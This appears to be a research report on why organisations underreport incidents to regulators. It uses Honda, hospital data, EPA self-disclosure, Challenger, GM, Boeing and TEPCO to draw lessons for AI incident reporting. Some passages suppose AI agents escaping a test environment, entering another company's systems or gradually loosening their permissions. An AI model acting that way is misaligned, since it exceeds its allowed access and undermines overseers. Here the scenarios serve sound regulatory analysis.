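Car makers in the United States must send early warning reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every quarter. These list the deaths and injuries that people have attributed to the company's vehicles and give totals for complaints, warranty claims and other possible signs of a defect. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced that Honda would pay two penalties of $35 million, each the most the law allowed, for failing to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014, as well as certain warranty claims.

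Honda had reported 1,114 claims over the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so about 61 per cent of claims went unreported. Eight of the unreported claims involved ruptured Takata air bags, which had already led to huge recalls (Nawaguna, 2015, *Honda will pay 70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*).

The second source in this case was Honda's own filing system. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014), by a lawyer Honda had hired, examined how claims passed from the legal department's case database to the office that reported to NHTSA. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda admitted that it had failed to enter the dates some claims arrived, so its system left them out of the reports. Coding problems had removed others, and Honda had also interpreted "notice" too narrowly,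 which excluded certain documents from third parties.

In 2011, an employee noticed a problem with the dates, according to Honda's *Questions and Answers* (2014). Honda began the audit in September 2014. The next month, the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, wrote to NHTSA alleging that Honda was not reporting all its claims, and the agency opened an investigation, according to WVPE's *Honda fined 70 million underreporting deaths and injuries*.

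For eleven years NHTSA had received an average of about 100 death and injury claims a year from Honda. Nobody could tell from that number alone whether it was nearly all of Honda's claims or a small part of them. The 61 per cent covers only claims on file at Honda, so it leaves out any injury that Honda never heard about.

### Does severity protect against omission?

Serious events are only modestly more likely to be reported than minor ones in some of these systems, and no more likely in others.

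| Events | Share missed, less serious or all | Share missed, more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions in general practice (Hazell and Shakir) | 95% (all reactions) | 80% |
| Harm in US hospitals, 2008 (HHS OIG) | 86% (temporary harm) | 87% (longer stay, life support, permanent disability or death) |
| Work injuries missing from Sweden's official register, 2013 (Kreshpaj and colleagues) | 30% (no hospital or specialist care) | 21% (admitted to hospital) |

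Hospital staff in the 2008 sample reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. In the 2018 sample, severe events were also no more likely to be reported than milder ones. Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 95 per cent even for the more serious drug reactions in hospitals.

Whether an event gets reported may depend more on where it happens than on how severe it is. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening drug reaction in which the skin detaches. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes had reached the national monitoring programme. It also cites an Australian hospital that had reported 72 per cent of its severe skin reactions. One hospital isn't a fair comparison for a whole country, but the gap is far larger than any in the table.

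Whether staff report an event also depends on its type. Staff in the 2008 sample had reported all five falls with injury, but only one of 17 events related to catheters and none of the 24 cases of excess intravenous fluid. A fall is sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report it. The harms that staff didn't report were often known side effects, common occurrences or events without a visible mistake, and some appeared only after the patient had gone home.

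Serious events do, however, tend to leave records elsewhere. In Sweden, the insurer had records of an estimated 39 per cent of injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, but 84 per cent of those that put someone in hospital, so only 3 per cent of the hospital cases were missing from both sources, compared with 18 per cent of the minor ones. An authority that can consult a second source may therefore find most of the serious events that its own reports miss.

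### Why more reports may be good news

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report, so an increase can come from either. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said their own data were sometimes hard to interpret, for reasons such as this. In Ghana, reports of drug reactions rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Better reporting is a much more plausible explanation than medicines becoming ten times as dangerous.

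The American hospital studies measured harm separately from reports, so the two can be roughly compared. Care harmed 27 per cent of the Medicare patients in the 2008 sample and 25 per cent of those in the 2018 sample. If each harmed patient had one event, hospitals would have captured about 38 events per 1,000 patients in 2008 (270 × 0.14) and 88 in 2018 (250 × 0.35). Someone who saw only the captured events would conclude that harm had more than doubled, even though it had fallen slightly.

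This makes it risky to reward companies for low counts or penalise them for high ones, because a company will look worse for a while after it improves its monitoring and will seem to improve if it stops monitoring.

### What this means for a few large AI developers

There is no good reason to apply any of these percentages to AI incidents. A developer can log much of what its models do, so it may notice more incidents than staff on a busy hospital ward do. It may also notice fewer, if nobody reads the logs or the unwanted behaviour looks like ordinary work.

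One company's misreading of a rule also matters more when few companies report. A single hospital's mistake hardly affects a total drawn from thousands of hospitals, but if five AI developers each had a fifth of the reportable events, one developer's mistake could leave 20 per cent of them unreported, and it could last for years, as Honda's did.

Capture-recapture would be unreliable with so few events. If an authority had four incidents on its own list and three on another, and one of them appeared on both, it would estimate a total of 12. If two appeared on both, the estimate would fall to six, and if none did, the formula would give no estimate. Outsiders would also struggle to match the lists because reports under the EU and California rules are confidential. For incidents involving internal models, there may be no second list outside the company, and the formula cannot account for events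 that have no chance of appearing on one of the lists.

Some of these findings probably carry over to AI. Employers in Norway, nursing homes in the United States and Honda all had a legal duty to report, yet they left out between 30 and 61 per cent of what they should have reported. A legal duty is therefore weak evidence that reports are complete, and organisations may not report even serious events. The AI events most likely to go unreported are probably the gradual or frequent ones and those already on a list of known limitations, which resemble the harms that hospitals missed. A regulator could measure underreporting by repeating the hospital study at an AI developer. Independent reviewers would look for reportable events in a random sample of internal logs and check how many the company had reported. Rare incidents would need a very large sample, or one that concentrated on the riskiest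 uses.

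## Why would a company delay, narrow or withhold a report?

Some of the missing reports in medicine and the car industry came from mistakes, such as the dates that Honda failed to enter. But a company can also know about an event, understand the rule and still conclude that reporting would hurt it more than staying silent. Economists have studied that choice since the 1980s. They usually model the company as a single decision-maker that knows everything its staff know, which leaves out the ways information gets lost between engineers and managers.

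### The price of silence

Suppose a company has broken a rule. The authority has a probability *p* of finding out by itself, and will then impose a sanction *S*, so silence costs the company *pS* on average. If reporting costs *r*, a company that cares only about money will report when

*r* ≤ *pS*.

With a 10 per cent chance of detection and a fine of €15 million, the expected fine, *pS*, is €1.5 million. No such company would come forward if the authority fined self-reporters the full €15 million, but all of them would if it charged slightly less than €1.5 million. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the best scheme of this kind in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The discount barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay about €1.5 million either way. The authority also saves the cost of catching the companies that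 report, and those companies pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full fine.

However, an AI incident may break no rule, and a developer can still breach the EU AI Act by failing to report it. Reporting such an incident brings no fine, so *r* consists of staff time, the authority's follow-up questions and, if the news gets out, lawsuits and lost sales.

Suppose lawsuits and lost sales would cost €5 million once the event became known, however that happened. Reporting then costs €5 million if the report becomes public. Silence costs 10 per cent of €20 million (the fine plus the same €5 million), which is €2 million. The company saves €3 million by keeping quiet, even though the authority charges nothing for a report. To reverse the result, the authority would have to raise the chance of detection to 25 per cent or the fine to €45 million. If *L* stands for the lawsuits and lost sales,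 and *r* now covers only the other costs of reporting, the company reports when

*r* ≤ *pS* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The largest AI developers face higher fines than this, because the Act's ceiling rises with turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to 3 per cent of it, or €300 million. If the chance of detection were still 10 per cent, the developer would report as long as the publicity cost it less than about €33 million. Confidential reports, which the EU and California both provide for, reduce *L* further, although a company can't be sure that a report will stay confidential.

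The formula also helps explain why serious events are often no more likely than minor ones to reach an authority. A serious event is usually harder to hide, which raises *p*, but it also brings bigger lawsuits and drives away more customers. For an event involving an internal model, *p* may depend almost entirely on whether an employee speaks out.

### What companies confessed to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tested, on a large scale, a discount on fines for companies that report their own violations. One part of an EPA fine recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation. Under the Audit Policy of 1995, the EPA waives the gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly (within 21 days, under the revised policy of 2000), corrects it within 60 days and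 meets several other conditions. It waives 75 per cent if the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions.

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations under the EPA's Audit Policy, and the EPA called use of the policy widespread. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations from the policy's case files for 1994 to 1999 with those that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations, but only 17 per cent of the others. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in an ordinary administrative case, and fines in court cases were far higher. In one case the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations, of which 511 were failures to notify authorities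 about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the discount may have caused this pattern. Let *x* be the gravity part's share of the total fine *F*. A company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), while one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*, where *p* is the chance of detection, so reporting is cheaper when *x* > 1 − *p*. If *p* is 10 per cent, the gravity part has to exceed 90 per cent of the fine. In GTE's case it was 98 per cent, because the company had saved only $52,264 by not filing the notices. A factory that has saved millions by not treating its waste water would get a much smaller discount. Because *F* cancels out of the comparison, a higher fine would not make the factory more willing to report.

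The data didn't allow a proper test of this explanation, and there are others. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find. Private citizens can sue over some illegal emissions but generally not over a form that the company filed late. Some companies may have reported small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. The policy also excluded violations that had caused, or might cause, serious harm, which would raise the share of paperwork violations even if every company were honest. The figures therefore don't prove that companies were hiding their emissions, but they do show that an agency can collect thousands of voluntary reports and learn little about the violations it spends most of its effort on.

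Self-reporting can also improve a company's relationship with its regulator, a benefit that the formula leaves out. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied facilities that had disclosed violations and committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either at facilities with poor ones. A regulator can therefore learn something from a company's willingness to report its own violations if it already knows the company's history, but AI regulators are too new to have much of that history.

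Like the companies in these models, AI developers are few and will deal with the same officials for years. A developer caught concealing an incident could lose its credibility in every later dispute, so it risks more than a single fine by staying silent. The models fit less well when nobody is sure whether an event is reportable, because a company can then leave it out and believe that it has complied.

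### Why silence isn't always bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that companies will disclose even bad information when no law requires it. In an example of this argument, sellers' products vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

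If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, so any seller above 0.5 would gain by proving its quality. Buyers would then realise that the silent sellers were all below 0.5 and offer them only 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

The argument that sellers will disclose even bad information depends on buyers knowing that the seller has it. In practice, managers often keep quiet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained this by supposing that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how a seller with bad enough information can then pass for one that has none.

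Suppose half of the sellers know their quality and the other half don't, and a seller can't prove that it doesn't know. Informed sellers disclose if their quality is above some threshold *t*. Two groups are then silent. The uninformed sellers are half of the total, with an average quality of ½. The informed sellers below *t* are a share *t*/2 of the total, with an average quality of *t*/2. Buyers can't tell the groups apart, so they pay every silent seller the combined average:

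(½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*).

A seller exactly at the threshold must get the same price whether it discloses its quality or stays silent, so this average equals *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed sellers below 0.41 stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.41. A seller with a quality of 0.1 gets about four times what its product is worth. About 29 per cent of the silent sellers are withholding what they know, but buyers can't tell which ones.

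The threshold falls slowly as more sellers become informed. If 90 per cent of sellers know their quality, those who know it is below 0.24 stay silent. Even if 99 per cent know, the bottom 9 per cent of informed sellers still stay silent.

Unravelling can also fail because people are too trusting. In a study by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, volunteers played a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold a piece of information that a receiver had to guess. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A regulator rarely gets such feedback, because when a company successfully hides an incident, the regulator never learns that its guess was wrong.

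In AI, the unravelling argument works best for system cards. If one developer publishes its model's score on a well-known safety test and a rival doesn't, customers can reasonably suspect that the rival got a bad score, since any large developer could run the test. The argument works badly for incidents, because outsiders don't know whether the company noticed anything, and even an honest company has trouble proving that nothing happened. A regulator could partly fix this by requiring developers to monitor and keep logs, which would make "we didn't know" a less believable explanation for silence.

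Cyber-attacks are a close comparison, because outsiders usually can't see them either. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarised their study of attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies' shares fell 0.72 per cent over the next month when they disclosed an attack immediately, compared with 3.56 per cent when they kept quiet and outsiders discovered it. The researchers estimated that managers disclosed an attack only once investors already saw about a 40 per cent chance that it had happened.

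If both losses applied to the same attack, a company would do better to disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above about 20 per cent (0.72 / 3.56). But the hidden attacks were more severe, judging by the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records. Part of the larger loss therefore comes from the damage rather than the concealment, so the true break-even point is probably higher. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered. Companies most often said they kept quiet because the attack was immaterial, but the researchers think they were more likely trying to avoid the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure.

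### The incentive not to look

A company can't report what it doesn't know, and a duty to report can give it a reason not to find out. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will decline to test its product only if it would have to disclose the result. Without that duty, a seller could test and hide a bad result, so buyers treat silence as a sign of one. The seller therefore tests and discloses. Under a duty that everyone obeys, buyers can infer from silence that the seller never ran the test, so they assume average quality. The seller can then avoid the risk of a bad result by not testing.

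The same reasoning applies to a developer that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance one of its agents has done something reportable. A review of the logs would cost €200,000 and show for certain whether it had. As before, the event would cost the developer €5 million if it became known, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it themselves.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Review the logs and report anything found | €1.2 million |
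| Review the logs and hide anything found (€15 million fine if caught) | €0.6 million |
| Don't review the logs | €0.1 million |

Raising the fine for concealment makes hiding an event more expensive but doesn't change the bottom row, because a company that never knew about an event hasn't concealed it. A much larger fine would stop this company from hiding what it found, but the company would still do better not to look.

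The table leaves out the main benefit of a review, which is that the company can fix the fault it finds. In this example, even if the developer reports honestly, the review is worthwhile if catching the problem early would save it more than €5.5 million. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to find faults that customers would notice, so the incentive not to look for those is probably weak. It is likely to be stronger for problems that stay inside the company, such as a gradual loosening of an agent's permissions.

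Some rules already limit this incentive. Under the EU Code of Practice, for instance, deadlines start once a company has a reasonable suspicion, and signatories commit to look for outside reports of harm. Environmental audits often depend on the company's own measurements. Occidental Petroleum, a Texas operator, had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks. As another remedy for such audits, Pfaff and Sanchirico propose reducing a company's fine to the extent that its own investigation helped the authority find the violation, whether or not the company had disclosed it. The expected fine would then be about the same whether or not the company looked.

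### Good reasons to wait

Some reports are late or incomplete because the developer does not yet know what happened. On the first day, it may know only that an agent connected to an unfamiliar server, and it may take a week to work out whether this was a break-in, a configuration error or part of a test. Staged reports deal with this problem. US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a listed company to disclose a cyber-incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. If facts are missing, the company files an amendment within four business days of learning them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

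The four-day deadline starts when the company decides that an incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay. Of 41 companies that disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 26 used a voluntary section of the form and 15 used the mandatory one. This may be harmless, since the SEC had pointed companies to the voluntary section for incidents they didn't consider material, and investors heard about all 41. But Greenberg Traurig also found that amendments often didn't make clear when the company had learned the new facts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it reported them late.

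An unpatched vulnerability is a good reason to delay publication. If an agent escaped a test environment and the developer published the method before fixing the weakness, other people could exploit it. The vulnerability is a much weaker reason to delay a confidential report to the regulator, because attackers would learn about it only if the report leaked.

Trade secrets can justify leaving details out of a report. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls information "proprietary" if disclosing it would reduce the company's future cash flows. An AI incident report might reveal a training method or the existence of an unreleased model. A developer could reasonably keep such details from the public and still give the regulator the date, the harm and the cause.

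A company may also delay a report for the sake of other organisations. If an agent has entered another company's systems, that company may need time to secure them before the news gets out, and police may ask for silence while they investigate. New York now requires companies to notify people affected by a data breach within 30 days of discovering it, as SHRM's *New York State Enacts Immediate Update to Breach Notification* explains. The state still lets companies delay for the needs of law enforcement, but no longer to determine the extent of the breach and repair their systems. Police requests may be rare, since Amir, Levi and Livne found none among the hidden attacks in their sample.

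A company with something to hide can give all of these reasons too, so researchers have looked for signs of tactical delay. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* compared the dates of American breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 with how heavy the news was in the *Wall Street Journal*. On days when companies could predict unusually heavy news (one standard deviation above average), they announced 4.44 per cent more breaches. The effect was stronger for severe breaches and those with internal causes. Overall, the effect was small, so most announcements probably weren't timed this way, but companies lost much less market value when they announced on busy news days. The median loss was $85 million on those days, compared with $347 million on an average news day.

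Some companies may also misstate when they discovered a breach. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, studied 250 serious incidents between 2010 and 2021 for which companies had given a discovery date. Executives and other insiders sold unusually many shares in the ten trading days before that date, then returned to normal, which suggests that some already knew of the breach. These extra sales occurred in about 24 per cent of the incidents, averaged about $1 million and avoided a later loss of 4.8 per cent. Similar companies that hadn't suffered a breach showed no comparable jump. The evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the true discovery dates, and an executive might hear a rumour before the company had established anything. But the companies whose insiders made these sales also tended to file near the end of the period the law allowed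 and to describe their repairs in more detail, possibly because they had used the extra days to make them.

Lin and She found that misdating was more likely when an incident was severe and when the company faced a deadline. A fixed deadline gives companies a reason to move the starting date, but it is easier to enforce than the usual alternative in American state laws, a duty to notify consumers "without unreasonable delay". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) describes that wording as difficult to enforce and counts only 20 states that set a number of days.

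The numerical deadlines for AI incidents in the EU Code, California and Illinois all start when the developer knew or had reason to believe that an incident had occurred, so a developer could make a late report look on time by misstating that date. Misdating was less common at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. An AI regulator could also check the date against time-stamped logs and internal messages, if it has the power to demand them.

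## How does information get lost inside a company before it reaches the regulator?

Unlike the single decision-maker in economists' models, a real company can fail to report a fault that its engineers know about. The people who write to the regulator may never have heard of it, or everyone may know about it and think it is normal. Both happened in the cases of the space shuttle Challenger, General Motors and Boeing. There is little evidence of deliberate deception in the years before the Challenger accident, but a great deal at Tokyo Electric Power. At General Motors and Boeing, there was confusion at first and concealment later.

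### Challenger and the moving standard

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, damage the design did not allow for. They identified a cause, corrected it and kept flying, and did the same when damage appeared again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to accept the risk because the shuttle kept returning.

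The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger accident. A group accepts a departure from its standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes part of the standard for the next decision. Suppose engineers accept any damage up to 20 per cent worse than the worst they have accepted before. After five such decisions, they can accept damage about two and a half times the original limit (1.2⁵ = 2.49), although nobody approved an increase of more than 20 per cent at once. An overseer who asks to hear only about unusual results may hear nothing, because each result looks much like the last.

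The earlier safe flights were also weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle launch. Even if every launch had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, there would be about a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe launches in a row.

In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past an O-ring. The temperature at the joint had been 53°F (12°C). On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast for the launch site was 22°F, and 34 people in three locations discussed it by telephone, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*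 describes how a firm limit had softened into the statement that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know the engineers had objected. For just over four years, engineers had noticed damage to the booster seals and NASA had classed it as acceptable. The night before the launch, managers heard a clear warning and did not pass it up. The overseers were NASA's own senior managers, but a report to an outside regulator goes through the same steps.

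People still disagree about why NASA launched Challenger. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the Rogers Commission and the press concluded that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Social scientists preferred "groupthink", in which a close-knit team talks itself out of its doubts. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* notes that this theory dominated until Diane Vaughan's book appeared. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that she also blamed knowledge scattered across separate, secretive parts of the organisation.

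These explanations are compatible. Years of accepted damage made the engineers' evidence look weak, and schedule pressure could also have made managers less willing to wait for better evidence. But the difference matters to a regulator, because a heavier penalty might deter managers who knowingly gamble but would do little about managers who sincerely believe the system is safe. The gradual loosening of an AI agent's permissions that Carlucci and colleagues describe could happen in the same way, without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

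### What nobody at General Motors put together

General Motors had all the information it needed to find a defect that caused at least 15 deaths, but different people held different parts of it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so the key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash.

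| When | Who knew | What they knew | What they or GM's investigators lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The switch's design engineer | The switch was weaker than GM's specification required | Any link to airbags |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers handling complaints | Cars were stalling because the key slipped | That a slipped key also disabled the airbags |
| 2006 | The design engineer | He had approved a stronger switch under the same part number | Investigators did not know that the part had changed |
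| 2007 | A university team and a crash investigator, both outside GM | The slipped key explained an airbag failure | GM's switch investigators did not see the crash investigator's report |
| 2011 | GM's safety investigators and lawyers | Airbags were failing in a pattern, and the switch might be the cause | Why the failures fell so sharply after the 2007 model year |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's family | Old and new switches were different inside | – |

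GM's crucial mistake was to class stalling as an inconvenience. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) was written by a lawyer GM hired to investigate, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. It says that in February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice about the weak switch, suggesting that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings, but did not send the notice to customers. In March 2005 engineers presented two "best solutions" to a committee, and neither would have improved the switch itself. Because the engineers saw stalling as a matter of convenience, GM's committees debated whether a repair was worth the cost. They rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

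The first death that investigators attributed to the switch occurred that July, according to CTV News' *General Motors ignition switch recall timeline*. GM had an electronic copy of the crash investigator's 2007 report in its files that year, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The unchanged part number also confused investigators for years. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that they could not understand why accident data differed so much between model years if the switch was the same, and that the design engineer wrongly told them he had never changed it.

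GM's choice of words made warnings harder to recognise. In a 2008 presentation, GM told staff to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. Lawyers have a reason to give such advice, since plaintiffs can quote internal documents in court. But a manager who reads that a switch "does not perform to design" has less reason to ask whether anyone could die.

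GM notified the US road safety agency, NHTSA, on 7 February 2014, almost nine years after the notice to dealers. For most of that time the report failed at the second step, because nobody had classed the fault as a safety defect. American law gives a car maker five working days to notify NHTSA once it has determined that a defect is related to safety, so the deadline does not start while its engineers believe the defect is only an inconvenience.

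Valukas told a House hearing that GM staff had treated the switch as a convenience matter until about 2009. He found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld information they considered safety-related. Federal prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion about the last part of the delay. By spring 2012, investigating engineers and some supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could disable airbags, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Yet staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until GM could fully explain the problem and present a solution. They took about 20 months, and at least twice gave NHTSA misleadingly incomplete presentations about how promptly GM dealt with safety problems.

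Critics also doubt that the earlier years were just a misunderstanding. Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls and that GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power was a safety defect. It also accuses Valukas of ignoring 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars that GM had sent to NHTSA, which missed the defect too. The legal history makes it hard to believe that the whole company thought stalling was harmless, but it does not show that the engineers working on the Cobalt knew that history. If GM's lawyers knew it and the engineers did not, this is another case of information not reaching the people in the company who needed it.

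GM was still delaying in the last weeks before it reported the defect. Its recall team met on 17 December 2013 without agreeing to report it and did not meet again until 31 January, according to NHTSA (2014). GM paid the maximum civil penalty of $35 million. Its settlement with NHTSA also bars it from postponing a recall decision on the grounds that it has not yet found the precise cause or a remedy, which addresses a common reason for delay more directly than a fine does.

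### Boeing told one part of the FAA

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) is flight software that can push an aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to lift the nose during one test manoeuvre, a sharp high-speed turn that passengers would not normally experience.

One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set the training that pilots would need. Boeing dealt with the two groups through separate teams. In June 2015 its technical pilots told the training group that MCAS could work only in the high-speed turn. Boeing later extended the software's range from Mach 0.6–0.8 down to Mach 0.2, which included the speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who assessed airworthiness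 but not those who set training, according to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in its agreement with the Department of Justice (2021).

The training decision was worth a lot of money. Pilots could complete "Level B" training in a few hours on a tablet, while "Level D" required a full flight simulator. Boeing had designed the aircraft to need no more than Level B. In December 2014 its chief technical pilot wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars". The FAA provisionally granted Level B on 16 August 2016, assuming Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

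On 15 November 2016 the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. Until that day, the failure was organisational. Boeing's engineers knew about the wider range, but the people responsible for telling the training group did not, so the report had stopped at the third step, inside the firm.

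After that day, according to the statement of facts, the two pilots deliberately hid what they knew. A senior engineer confirmed the change to the chief technical pilot. Within a week, the pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January 2017. The report the FAA published that July didn't mention MCAS, and neither did airlines' manuals. The training group learned about the wider range only after a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, almost two years after the simulator session, killing 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

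The dishonesty of two employees may be too simple an explanation. A Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022, and the congressional investigation had already found wider causes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures, faulty assumptions about design and performance, and a "culture of concealment" among the main ones. The committee's report, written by its majority staff, also blamed a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

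The statement of facts gives the committee's view some support, because it shows that Boeing's engineers changed a flight control system without making sure that the company's technical pilots knew. Honest pilots would have corrected the FAA in November 2016, but they would still have found out about the change by accident. A later agreement with the Department of Justice also records that Boeing broke its 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance and ethics programme.

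An AI developer could make a similar mistake without lying to anyone. If it reports to the AI Office and several American states, it might update one authority and leave another with an old description of the same model.

### Black paint at Fukushima

At Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), staff knew about cracks in nuclear reactors and falsified records to hide them. General Electric carried out inspections for TEPCO, many of which had both an English and a Japanese report. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* lists 16 cases at three power stations, mostly from the 1990s. Nine concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. In all nine, the Japanese reports left out cracks or signs of cracks, though the English reports usually mentioned them.

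TEPCO concealed cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi plant both physically and in its reports. In 1993 inspectors found a crack in a pipe that sprays water onto the core of Unit 1. Staff fitted four clamps and painted them black so that nobody would notice them. TEPCO did not tell the ministry that regulated nuclear power about the crack until 1999, and then gave a false date for its discovery. In 1998 the ministry sent inspectors to Unit 2 after an anonymous tip about cracks. TEPCO had the descriptions of the cracks deleted from the English report to match the Japanese one, and a metal plate hid cracks on the old shroud when the inspectors examined it.

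According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, the ministry first asked TEPCO about one of the cases, a 1989 inspection of a steam dryer, by telephone on 4 July 2000. TEPCO answered in writing the next day. But GE did not tell TEPCO about another 24 suspicious cases until May 2002, and the public first heard about the affair on 29 August 2002, 13 years after the inspection. TEPCO's chairman and president announced their resignations within a week.

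TEPCO's internal investigators interviewed about 70 people. Maintenance staff mainly wanted to finish inspections and restart their reactors on schedule, according to TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*. The reporting threshold was unclear, and the regulator could take a long time to approve a new repair method. Staff came to believe they didn't have to report faults that posed no danger. They deleted records of faults and repairs to avoid arguments about whether they should have reported them, and changed discovery dates to make the records consistent.

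That belief about reporting was a failure at the second step, and many who held it were probably sincere. The deletions were deception at the fourth step. An engineer who thinks a crack is harmless can record it and explain why, so painting a clamp black makes sense only if the engineer expects an inspector to disagree.

Some of GE's suspicions were matters of opinion. TEPCO found nothing inappropriate in 13 of the 29 cases, most of which involved worn or slightly loose parts. Japan's nuclear safety agency provisionally cleared 14 and attributed those accusations to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). TEPCO also maintained that none of the 16 inappropriate cases had compromised safety, but it had an obvious interest in describing its misconduct as a paperwork problem, and the agency thought six of the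 29 might involve breaches of technical requirements.

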